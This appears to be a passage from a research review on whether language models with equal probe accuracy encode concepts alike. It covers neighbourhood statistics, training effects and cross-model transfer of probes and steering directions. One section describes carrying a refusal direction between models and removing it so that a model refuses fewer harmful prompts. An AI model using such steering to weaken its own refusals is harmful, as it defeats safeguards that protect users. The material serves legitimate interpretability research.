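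The two measures also relate differently in different architectures. In ResNet-152, clusters began to agree with the animal–object division at about the layer where probe accuracy levelled off. In the vision transformer, they began to agree around block 7, about four blocks before probe accuracy levelled off. A researcher who chooses the layer where probe accuracy levels off would therefore find the clusters at different stages of development in the two networks.

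In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that what makes two examples neighbours in a language model changes greatly across layers. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun, and took the hidden state of that noun in Qwen3-8B. Some sets repeated a few nouns in hundreds of contexts, while others used thousands of nouns a few times each. For each passage, they took as many nearest neighbours as there were other passages ending in the same noun, then counted how many of those neighbours ended in that noun.

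In the early and middle layers, the share of a passage's neighbours with the same last word was close to 1 for every set, whatever the preceding sentences were about. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for sets with many different nouns. That is still far above chance, which is below 0.001 for sets with thousands of nouns. The researchers don't fully understand the decline.

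Osman and colleagues trained no probes, so their results bear only indirectly on probe accuracy. But Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes did best around the middle of the network, where same-word neighbours dominated in Qwen3-8B. If truth datasets behave similarly, k* at such a layer would mostly reflect the word clusters described earlier, while k* near the output would measure something else. Taking the hidden state from the full stop may weaken the effect.

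### A procedure for choosing the layer

Researchers can prevent most of these problems by planning the comparison as follows:

1. Fix the rule before computing any neighbourhood statistic. For a comparison of neighbourhoods, the same relative depth is usually the better main rule, because the best-probe layer can fall at different stages in different models. The plan should name the depth and state how to round it to a layer. If it uses the best-probe layer instead, it should say how to break ties and test equally many layers in each model.

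2. Choose the layer on separate data. One set of statements trains the probes, a second selects the layer, and a third provides the reported accuracy and k*. Statements that form a true–false pair belong in the same set. Separate data matter for k* as well, because a layer that happens to separate one sample of statements unusually well may also show purer neighbourhoods on that sample.

3. Report the full curve. For every layer, this means the probe accuracy and the mean, standard deviation and skew of k*. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) summarises accuracy curves by the first layer that reaches 0.6 and the share of layers that do. For truth on simple statements, a threshold of 0.6 would be too low to be useful, so a better summary is the range of layers whose accuracy is within 0.01 of the best.

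If two models' ranges of k* skew across layer choices overlap, which model has the higher skew may depend on the layers the researcher picked. If every skew in one model's range is higher than every skew in the other's, the rule for choosing layers can't explain the difference.

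## Could differences in training produce different local structure?

Training can change which examples are neighbours while accuracy stays almost the same, but we can't yet tell whether training explains the differences between Qwen, Mistral, Phi and OLMo. The released models differ in data, tokenizer, architecture, size and post-training all at once, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

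Some of the differences could affect neighbourhoods. The Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token (tied embeddings), while the larger ones use two matrices. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini only in an instruction-tuned form. Shukla doesn't say whether the other models were base or instruction-tuned, so the comparison may mix the two. The training data are the hardest to compare, because only OLMo-2's are public.

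### Release date and family

The current version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) compares 43 language models from 10 families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. It examines which properties of a sentence determine how far its hidden state is from those of other sentences.

Jalouzot and colleagues generated about 7,700 sentences containing relative clauses and described each by 12 features, such as its verb and the type of clause. For every layer, they fitted a distance function over these features so that its ranking of sentence pairs matched the ranking by Euclidean distance in the model as closely as possible. A feature's importance is how much the rank correlation between the two sets of distances drops when the feature's values are shuffled. The importances at all layers form a model's profile, and they compared these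 profiles for every pair of models.

Release date was the best predictor of how similar two profiles were, followed by model family. Parameter count, number of training tokens and depth mattered less. Broad architecture type (transformer, state-space model or recurrent network) mattered little.

Jalouzot and colleagues used release date as a proxy for choices that changed together over the years, including normalisation, the type of attention, and training data that they couldn't easily get details about. The result suggests that training and design matter more than size, but it doesn't show which choices matter.

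One of their examples resembles the differences that Shukla found. Sentences clustered clearly by clause type at layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B and layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a state-space model, but hardly at all at layer 16 of Qwen3-4B. This is surprising because Qwen3-4B is closer than Mamba-790M to Pythia-6.9B in size and architecture. However, the researchers picked the most and least similar layers. They also trained no probes, so clause type may be harder to decode from the Qwen layer too. Of the four families in Shukla's study, only OLMo-2 is among the ten.

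### Fine-tuning

Stronger evidence comes from changing the training of a single model. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra et al., NeurIPS 2024) compares two ways to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the researchers chose the training data so that the fine-tuned model would be about as accurate as the original model with five examples in its prompt.

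They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with answers labelled A to D. At each layer, they compared density-peak clusters of the last-token hidden states with the answer letters, again using the adjusted Rand index. These are the results for the second half of each network:

| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Index, fine-tuned | Index, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62% | about 0.20 | below 0.05 |
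| Llama-3-8B | 65% | about 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.5% | about 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

In the two smaller models, fine-tuning produced much sharper answer clusters than few-shot prompting. Doimo and colleagues point out that classes can be linearly separable without forming separate peaks, because hidden states may lie just on the correct side of a boundary. As a model becomes more confident, its hidden states move away from the boundary and the peaks become distinct. In Llama-3-70B the two methods gave similar clusters, so the difference may also be small in today's more accurate models.

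The prompts and the weights both differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. A cleaner comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompts, with no solved examples. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the neighbour overlap between the two versions fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, so fine-tuning had replaced about 70% of a question's neighbours. Accuracy hardly changed in Llama-3-8B, where the original model already answered more than 62% of the questions correctly. The original model's late clusters contained the four letters in roughly equal shares, whereas over 90% of the questions in a typical fine-tuned cluster had the same letter.

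But these accuracies are for the models' own answers, not for probes. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to output the same label they then used to judge the clusters. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't train a model to label isolated statements as true or false, so its effect on truth clusters could be much weaker.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic answers, where a model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both a 70B and an 8B Llama model, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

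Post-training therefore changed how these models represent the relationship between different kinds of truth. However, Ying and colleagues compared probe directions and did not compare which statements are neighbours.

### What a network learns first

The order in which a network learns two properties can affect how far apart it places examples that differ in them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 bits: an easy one, the value of one bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd.

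The networks classified both properties perfectly on new inputs. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only around 5%, according to the follow-up *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The networks' output layer is a linear classifier, so a linear probe on the last hidden layer could also score 100% for both.

We can convert these shares of variance into distances. If a property has two equally common values and explains a share r of the variance, the average squared distance between examples with different values is

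(1 + r)/(1 − r)

times the average between examples with the same value. That is 3 for the easy property but only about 1.1 for the hard one. Neighbours are therefore likely to share the easy property, but may often differ in the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained some networks on the hard property first. This narrowed the gap in variance, although the easy property still explained more. The architecture and the two tasks stayed the same, so the change in training order altered the scale of each property. This is close to the controlled experiment we need, but it measured variance rather than neighbours.

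How often a property occurs has a similar effect. Properties present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though accuracy was perfect for both. The researchers suggest that a network learns common properties earlier because they contribute to more of its weight updates. A speculative analogy is that a language model trained on more geography text might place true and false statements about cities farther apart.

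The direction of these biases varies between networks. Among image networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects, a plain convolutional network represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly. Colour was the easiest property for both to learn, so the architecture must have affected which property dominated.

Random starting weights can matter too. *Representation biases* reports that networks trained on the same hard properties from different starting weights could resemble each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier properties. One reason is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. Two models could therefore differ in their neighbourhoods even if their developers used the same training procedure.

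### Normalisation

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard length, can make truth linearly decodable when it wasn't before.

In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random, so recognising a false first pair helps to predict the second attribute. When there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the loss on that prediction by −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

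Without normalisation, the hidden state at the first attribute is the sum of a vector that depends on the subject, a vector that depends on the attribute, and a constant. A linear probe's score is therefore also the sum of a subject part, an attribute part, and a constant. The scores for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as the scores for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, because both totals contain the same subject and attribute parts, so no threshold can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

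The trained weights provide a way around this. Let e be the vector for a token as an input and u the vector for a token as a prediction. The subject and the attribute then add these terms:

- Subject x adds −α₁e(x) + β₁u(the correct attribute of x).
- Attribute y adds α₂e(the subject y belongs to) − β₂u(y).

The terms in a true pair refer to the same subject and the same attribute, so they partly or fully cancel, unlike those in a false pair. The squared length of the sum is therefore smaller for a true pair than for a false one, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

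Every hidden state at this position also contains the same position vector. Normalisation divides each hidden state by its length, so shorter hidden states end up with a larger coordinate along that vector. True pairs have shorter hidden states, so a threshold on that coordinate separates them from false pairs.

Ravfogel and colleagues don't discuss neighbours, but we can work them out from their construction. Let all four coefficients equal a and let the other position terms cancel, as in a special case of their theorem. Before normalisation, the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + a² for a false one. After normalisation, we get:

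| | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position coordinate of a true pair | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Position coordinate of a false pair | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Best probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Squared distance between two true pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared distance from a true pair to a false pair with the same attribute | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| k* of a true pair | 1 | highest possible |

At a = 2, the nearest neighbour of every true pair is a false one, provided that each attribute also appears in a false pair. At a = 3, every true pair is closer to all the other true pairs than to any false one. The switch happens at a = √6, or about 2.45. Two models could therefore use the same mechanism and both have perfect probe accuracy, but differ in whether a true pair's nearest neighbour is true or false, only because one has larger weights.

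In a version where the embeddings and attention were also learned, probes separated true from false after normalisation, but before it they did no better than guessing the more common class. With ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth only became linearly decodable after about 7,500. A higher ρ delayed this further, and at ρ = 1 it didn't happen. If language models learn to encode truth in this way, a corpus with fewer false statements might delay it.

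Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that the same mechanism operates in real language models, and present theirs as a proof of concept. They offer some evidence for the assumptions behind it. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict. Small transformers trained on simple factual sentences also memorised first and encoded truth later.

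Normalisation could still contribute to differences between model families, because the families apply it at different points. Doimo and colleagues note that Mistral-7B normalises at the start of each attention and feed-forward block. OLMo-2 instead normalises each block's output before adding it to the hidden state. The lengths of hidden states saved between blocks may therefore vary differently in the two families, and length affects which states are Euclidean neighbours. Repeating the k* calculation with every hidden state scaled to the same length would show how much of the gap between families comes from length.

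### Training checkpoints

Neighbourhoods may also keep changing after probe accuracy has levelled off. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the variance explained by the easy property kept growing long after accuracy on it was perfect, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard property. Two checkpoints of the same network could therefore have equal accuracy but different distances between classes.

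Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for something similar in language models. They probed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to changes in the hidden state along the directions the probe uses. They compared this with its sensitivity to changes along random directions, and subtracted the result for a probe trained on random labels.

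Sensitivity peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. Probe scores mostly rose steadily, but for some concepts the sensitivity peaked again later or remained high. The loss may therefore continue to reshape a concept's directions after a probe can read it well. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether examples changed neighbours. Nielsen and colleagues' finding that hubs develop during Pythia's training, described earlier, suggests that at least some neighbour lists change.

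### An experiment that would isolate training

None of these studies measures purity or k* in models that have matched probe accuracy and differ in only one aspect of training. Fu and colleagues came close when they trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same tokens, but the two models' probe scores differed widely.

A direct test would be to train two groups of models with the same architecture, tokenizer, size and number of training tokens, varying only one thing between the groups, such as the order of the data. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) uses a comparable design, with four models of the same architecture and size, to study how multilingual training data affects the similarities between languages.

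Each group needs several models with different random starting weights, because k* may vary between them even when the recipe is the same. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that switch languages during training, compares models trained on the same language from different starting weights as a baseline for the highest similarity one could expect. For k*, the difference between recipes should be clearly larger than the differences between models trained with the same recipe.

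The number of trained models limits the strength of the evidence, however many statements the researchers test. With three models per recipe, there are only 20 ways to assign three of the six models to each recipe, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1. With five per recipe, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008.

The probe accuracies must also match, and showing that they do requires harder statements and an equivalence test like Shkolnikov's. If one recipe produces less accurate probes, comparing it with an earlier checkpoint of the other could make the accuracies match, but the models would then also differ in how long they had trained. It would be cleaner to report that the recipes can't be matched on those statements.

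Training ten language models is expensive, but researchers can test the effect of post-training with released models. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B share their architecture, tokenizer and pretraining. Running both on the same plain statements, at the same layer and without a chat format, would show how far post-training shifts k* skew. If the shift were close to 1.80, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, post-training alone could produce a gap that large. A much smaller shift would make differences in pretraining or architecture more likely explanations.

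## What speaks for treating matched accuracy as evidence of a shared encoding?

The best argument for treating matched accuracy as evidence of a shared encoding is that a language model never uses the distances between its hidden states for different statements. It processes each statement separately, and each layer reads a hidden state by multiplying it by weight matrices. If two models' hidden states agree up to an invertible linear map, suitable weights can compute the same things from either model's states. On this view, the models' neighbours differ only because the researcher chose to measure Euclidean distance, and k* skew reflects the scale on which a model stores a concept rather than the concept itself.

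The argument works only if real models agree up to a linear map and matched accuracy is evidence that they do. Some theorems and a large experiment bear on these conditions.

### Models with identical outputs

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) ask in *All or None* what two models must have in common if they always make the same predictions. Theorems that answer this kind of question are called identifiability results because they show how far a model's outputs determine its internals.

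A language model computes a final hidden state f(x) for the text x and has a vector g(y) for each token y. It gives y a next-token probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any fixed reference token y₀, let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Then f(x)·g₀(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of y's probability to y₀'s.

Suppose a second model, with vectors f̃ and g̃, gives every token the same probability after every text. Then f(x)·g₀(y) = f̃(x)·g̃₀(y) for every x and y. If both models have d dimensions, choose d tokens whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent and make them the rows of a matrix G. Let G̃ contain the second model's vectors for the same tokens. Then G f(x) = G̃ f̃(x), and so

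f(x) = M f̃(x), where M = G⁻¹G̃.

M is the same for every text, so a single linear map relates the two models. The map is invertible if the hidden states f(x) also span all d dimensions. Marconato and colleagues call these requirements on the tokens and the hidden states the diversity condition.

Earlier work had already proved this case, and Marconato and colleagues extend it to models that have different numbers of dimensions or fail the diversity condition. Some directions in the hidden state may then have no effect on the predictions. For example, if the token vectors all lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space, the coordinate perpendicular to the plane can take any value without changing the output. When two models have identical outputs, only the parts of their hidden states that affect the output must agree up to a linear map. A probe can still read the unused coordinate, so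 the two models could differ in probe accuracy.

The paper's title refers to properties that either all models with the same outputs have or none of them has. One is a special kind of linear probing, in which the probe uses the hidden state for a text to predict how likely the model would be to answer "yes" or "no" if a question such as "Is the text written in English?" came next. The probe doesn't predict an external label such as truth. Either all or none of the models have this property, provided that it depends only on the parts of the hidden state that affect the output.

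The theorem's conditions are far from those of a typical probing study. It requires the two models to have the same vocabulary and exactly the same output probabilities, and it covers only the final hidden state, whereas researchers often probe middle layers. Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 use different tokenizers and make different predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a version of the result might hold for the tokens two vocabularies share. They also point out that models with enough capacity to match the training distribution exactly would have identical outputs, but real models may not match it exactly.

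Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee a nearly linear relationship. If the log ratios differ by a small error e, the calculation above gives f(x) = M f̃(x) + G⁻¹e, and G⁻¹ can make the error much larger. For example, if moving the hidden state by 1 in some direction changes the log ratios by only 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the log ratios could correspond to a displacement of 5.

Common measures of closeness between output distributions also give rare tokens very little weight. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, their log probabilities differ by 6.9, but the KL divergence rises by less than 0.00001 nats. These are worst cases, and real pairs of models may do much better.

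The theorem shows that two models are linearly related if its conditions hold and the models make equal predictions on every text. Equal probe accuracy on one concept is much weaker information, so the theorem doesn't show that two models with matched accuracy are linearly related.

### Carrying a refusal direction between models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether linear maps connect real models. It used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Phi-3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These give 110 ordered pairs of source and target models.

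For each pair of models, the researchers ran the same prompts through both and used ridge regression, without labels, to fit a linear map from the source's hidden states to the target's. They fit a general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, and another version on those questions plus prompts of the kind they would later use the map on.

Armstrong and colleagues' main test used a refusal direction, the average hidden state for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding this direction to a chat model's hidden states while it generates text can make it refuse harmless requests. To carry the direction to another model, they mapped the source model's hidden states for these instructions into the target model and took the difference between the two averages there.

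They then compared the carried direction with the target's own direction, applying both at the same strength. Recovery is the number of extra refusals the carried direction causes divided by the number the target's own direction causes.

They also transferred two tools that only read information. A correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions, picks answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA. For this tool, recovery is the share of the target's own gain over picking the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. A sentiment probe classifies reviews as positive or negative.

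| Data used for the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. The 95% interval for refusal is 37% to 70% with the general map and 99% to 106% with all the task prompts. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised the refusal figure to 102%. The refusal results cover 100 of the 110 pairs because Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, so it served only as a source.

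The controls show that the effect is specific to the carried direction. A random direction in the target recovered about 1% of the refusals, and a random source direction carried through the general map recovered about 0%. Armstrong and colleagues also removed the carried direction from the target's hidden states, which made the target refuse fewer harmful prompts. This effect was 82% as large as that of removing the target's own direction, and 101% as large when they carried a separate direction for each layer.

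With task prompts in the map, recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. Yet models from the same family arranged prompts more similarly. Armstrong and colleagues measured this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which takes the distance between every pair of prompts in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two models' distances. In a larger set of 17 models, the correlation averaged 0.71 within families and 0.53 across them.

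The families arrange prompts differently, but a refusal direction carries over equally well. This seems to support the argument that differences in distance don't matter.

### Why probes transfer when both models encode the label

Simple algebra shows that a probe will transfer between almost any two models from which a linear probe can read the label. Let the rows of S and T be two models' hidden states for the same statements, with the averages subtracted. Let W be the least-squares map from S to T, and let w_T be the weights of a probe trained on T. If we map the first model's hidden states into the second and apply this probe, the scores are

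S·W·w_T = P_S·T·w_T,

where P_S projects onto the space spanned by the columns of S, which contains every set of scores that a linear probe on S can produce.

If the probe works well on its own model, T·w_T is close to the vector of labels. If the label is also linearly decodable from S, the label vector lies close to the space that P_S projects onto, so the projection hardly changes it. The transferred probe's scores must therefore be close to the labels, whatever else the two models have in common. By Pythagoras, the scores' squared error is at most that of the probe on T plus that of the best least-squares probe on S.

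This holds for the statements used to fit the map, and much the same is true of new ones. W·w_T is exactly the probe we would get by training on S with the scores T·w_T as labels. Given enough data, it should generalise about as well as any other linear probe on S. We still need to test on held-out statements to rule out overfitting, but success there mainly shows that the label is decodable in both models.

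For example, suppose two models are built like model B in the earlier Gaussian example, with one coordinate for the concept and ten large nuisance coordinates. If the scatter in every coordinate is independent between the models, they share only each statement's label. Even with unlimited data, the best linear map from the first model to the second explains only 0.3% of the variance in the second model's hidden states, and a statement's neighbours in one model are almost unrelated to its neighbours in the other. Yet a probe carried through the map scores 97.7% on new statements, which matches either model's own probe. The average transfer accuracy of 0.996 in Shukla's unreviewed study therefore adds little to the finding that probes work well on each model separately.

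Armstrong and colleagues carried their tools the other way, from the source into the target, and used them on the target's own hidden states. A similar argument applies. Suppose the map is fitted to two equally large classes with labels +1 and −1, and the tool is the difference between the source's class means, δ_S. With enough data, the carried direction is

δ_S·W = 2 Cov(p, t),

where p is the score of the source's best least-squares probe and t is the target's hidden state. If the source's probe scores equal the labels, 2 Cov(p, t) is exactly the difference between the target's own class means. In effect, the source labels the prompts, and those labels are enough to find the direction in the target.

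The ARC results fit this explanation, because transfer was unreliable when the source model's own correctness direction did little or nothing to improve accuracy. This was the case for the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. With these models as sources, recovery ranged from −25% to 89% across targets, even with task prompts in the map. Every larger source recovered at least 86%.

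Carrying a probe from one model to another can still save work. Without labels, a direction found from 200 ARC questions in the target alone did worse than picking the most probable answer, while the carried direction recovered 88% of the gain. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a carried tool can replace labels in the target. That conclusion makes sense if the source supplies the labels, but the result isn't evidence that the two models have much else in common.

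### Does steering transfer show more?

Transferring a steering direction can show that the direction affects the target's behaviour, which transferring a probe can't. However, the study only included targets whose own refusal direction already worked. If the transferred direction is nearly the same as the target's own, it will also work, and the algebra shows that this can happen even when the models share little besides the label. In the toy example, the two directions are parallel, so they would have the same effect at equal strength.

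Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that the mechanism behind it corresponds across models. But Mistral-7B's results as a source suggest that the source only has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and doesn't need a working refusal mechanism. Mistral-7B's own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless prompts. Yet it was the source in 50 of the 500 runs that used 16 prompts per class, and only about 15 of the 500 recovered less than 80%, so most directions carried from Mistral-7B must have worked well.

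The 54% recovery with the general map is therefore better evidence of shared structure than the 102% with task prompts. If two models shared only the distinction between harmful and harmless instructions, a map fitted to ordinary questions would carry little of the refusal direction. The 54% suggests that the models also represent differences among ordinary questions in related ways. The amount they share seems to vary widely, since average recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. Some ordinary questions, such as medical ones, may also be closer to harmful requests than others, so the source could still be acting partly as a labeller.

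Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap between the two maps to coverage, which is how much a map's training prompts vary along the direction being carried. Their coverage score c is 1 when the prompts fully cover the direction and 0 when they don't vary along it at all. For refusal, the score averaged 0.46 when the training prompts were the maths problems, 0.88 when they were the general questions and 0.995 with task prompts added.

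They prove that if the two models are linearly related on the prompts, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, the angle is at most about 28° for the general map and 6° with task prompts. Across 3,500 runs, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.67 with refusal recovery.

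This correlation doesn't show that the models are linearly related beyond the label, because a source that only labels the prompts also needs prompts that differ in the relevant way.

The equal recovery within and across families comes from the maps with task prompts, where transfer is almost guaranteed. With the general map, refusal recovery was 58% within families and 53% across them, while ARC recovery was 45% within and 11% across. Both comparisons have wide, overlapping intervals, so it is unclear whether a shared family helps when transfer is harder.

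### How close are real models to a linear relationship?

The same study measured how well the maps predict whole hidden states, which is a more direct test of linear agreement. A map fitted to one domain explained 64% of the variance on new prompts from that domain a quarter of the way through the network, 48% halfway through, and 32% at the last layer.

At 48%, the predicted hidden state is typically wrong by about half the distance between two random prompts from the same domain. An error of that size could easily change which prompts are nearest. Neighbours may therefore differ because one model's hidden states are a stretched version of the other's, or because each model represents things that the other doesn't.

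Limited data probably accounts for some of the unexplained variance. Maps fitted to all nine domains explained 27% of the variance with 600 prompts and 47% with 5,400. Nonlinearity seems to account for less, since a flexible nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more.

The linear map also predicts poorly outside its training data. When Armstrong and colleagues tested a map fitted to one domain on the others, its R² averaged −1.94, which means its squared errors were almost three times as large as those from always predicting the domain's average hidden state. Even a map fitted to eight domains had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth. A map's accuracy on one set of statements, such as Shukla's cities and number comparisons, is therefore poor evidence that it would work on other text.

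### Which similarities remain after calibration?

Similarity scores can also make models look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper models can get higher scores purely by chance.

The effect of width is easiest to see in linear CKA, which Shkolnikov used to compare image encoders. A calculation based on Shkolnikov's results gives an expected CKA of roughly d/(n + d) for two unrelated sets of n Gaussian points in d dimensions with equal variance. With 400 statements and 4,000 dimensions, that is about 0.91.

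Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. In Armstrong and colleagues' data, CKA was 0.76 to 0.87 when prompts were correctly paired and 0.01 to 0.03 when the pairing was shuffled. An advantage of neighbour overlap is that its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items but not on the width.

When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, that score tends to rise by chance with the number of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average even for unrelated models. Scores from nearby layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

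To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle which item in one model is paired with which item in the other. They apply each shuffle to all layers and record the highest score. The 95th percentile of these scores replaces the chance level in the rescaling described earlier for neighbour overlap, and any score below it counts as 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Huh and colleagues had reported that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable, which was part of their evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. The next table shows how strongly a language model's capability correlates with its similarity to vision models before and after calibration:

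| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, bias-corrected version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Rigid alignment (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, the trend in neighbour overlap remained, whereas the trends in the global measures largely disappeared. A version of CKA that focuses on small distances showed no alignment, so the models became more similar in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and it is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis.

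Some global similarity remained. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, and the main change was the loss of the growth in similarity with capability. The language models were fairly old, from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families, and the study didn't compare them with each other. Width probably doesn't explain why Armstrong and colleagues found different RSA within and across families, because RSA stayed near zero at every width in simulations with unrelated data.

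A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and does not depend on the size of distances, while CKA is global and does. It therefore adds a global measure that does not depend on the size of distances. This measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every item, and counts how many links the two trees share.

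After calibration, more capable models also generally agreed more on these links. This suggests that models are converging on which items are related, both locally and globally, and that the Aristotelian hypothesis may be too narrow.

The follow-up also tested distances by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight of exp(−|log(D_A/D_B)|/τ), where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller τ penalises differences in length more heavily. With τ = 1, a 10% difference gives a weight of 0.91. With τ = 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, a 1% difference gives a weight of 0.37 and a 10% difference gives less than 0.0001. Few independently trained models would match that closely, so the low agreement under this setting doesn't mean that their distances are unrelated.

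These results weaken the argument that neighbours just reflect the researcher's choice of distance. If the scale of each direction were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect models trained on different data to share Euclidean neighbours more often than chance, let alone vision and language models. The overlap suggests that training tends to produce similar arrangements, so when a concept has different neighbours in two language models, the difference needs an explanation.

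### Why overlapping neighbours can have different labels

Convergence on shared neighbours need not conflict with the large differences in k* skew between model families, because the overlap between language models is far from complete. In Armstrong and colleagues' 17 models, the average overlap for k = 10 was between 0.31 and 0.44, depending on depth, so two models typically disagreed on about six of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours. Shukla found a similar range.

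Class geometry can still differ considerably. Shared neighbours contribute equally to an example's purity in both models, so its purity can differ between them by at most one minus their overlap. With an overlap of 0.4, its purity could be 1 in one model and 0.4 in the other.

k* can differ even more because, as the effect of hubs showed, it depends on a single neighbour. If many true statements have a false statement as their nearest neighbour in one model but not in the other, the two models could have very different k* skews despite an overlap far above chance.

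The convergence studies also average over many kinds of input and don't use labels. Two models may become more alike in how they group texts by topic or wording and still differ in whether a true statement's closest neighbours are true or false.

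## What should be checked before two models are said to encode a concept in the same way?

Two probes can have equal accuracy because the test is too easy, because they rely on a cue that correlates with the label, or because both models contain information that only one of them uses. Each possibility needs its own check. Claims about directions, distances or neighbours need further checks, because probe accuracy doesn't measure them.

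### Accuracies near the ceiling

A probe's accuracy can stay close to 100% while the model changes substantially. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, followed the code model OpenCoder-1.5B through training and probed it for 164 elements of Python. For the "for" loop, the probe had to distinguish the word "for" at the start of a loop from the same word in a string, a comment or a name. Median accuracy rose from 0.653 in the untrained network to 0.998 after 4 billion tokens of training. It was 0.999 both after 84 billion tokens and at the last checkpoint, after about 2 trillion.

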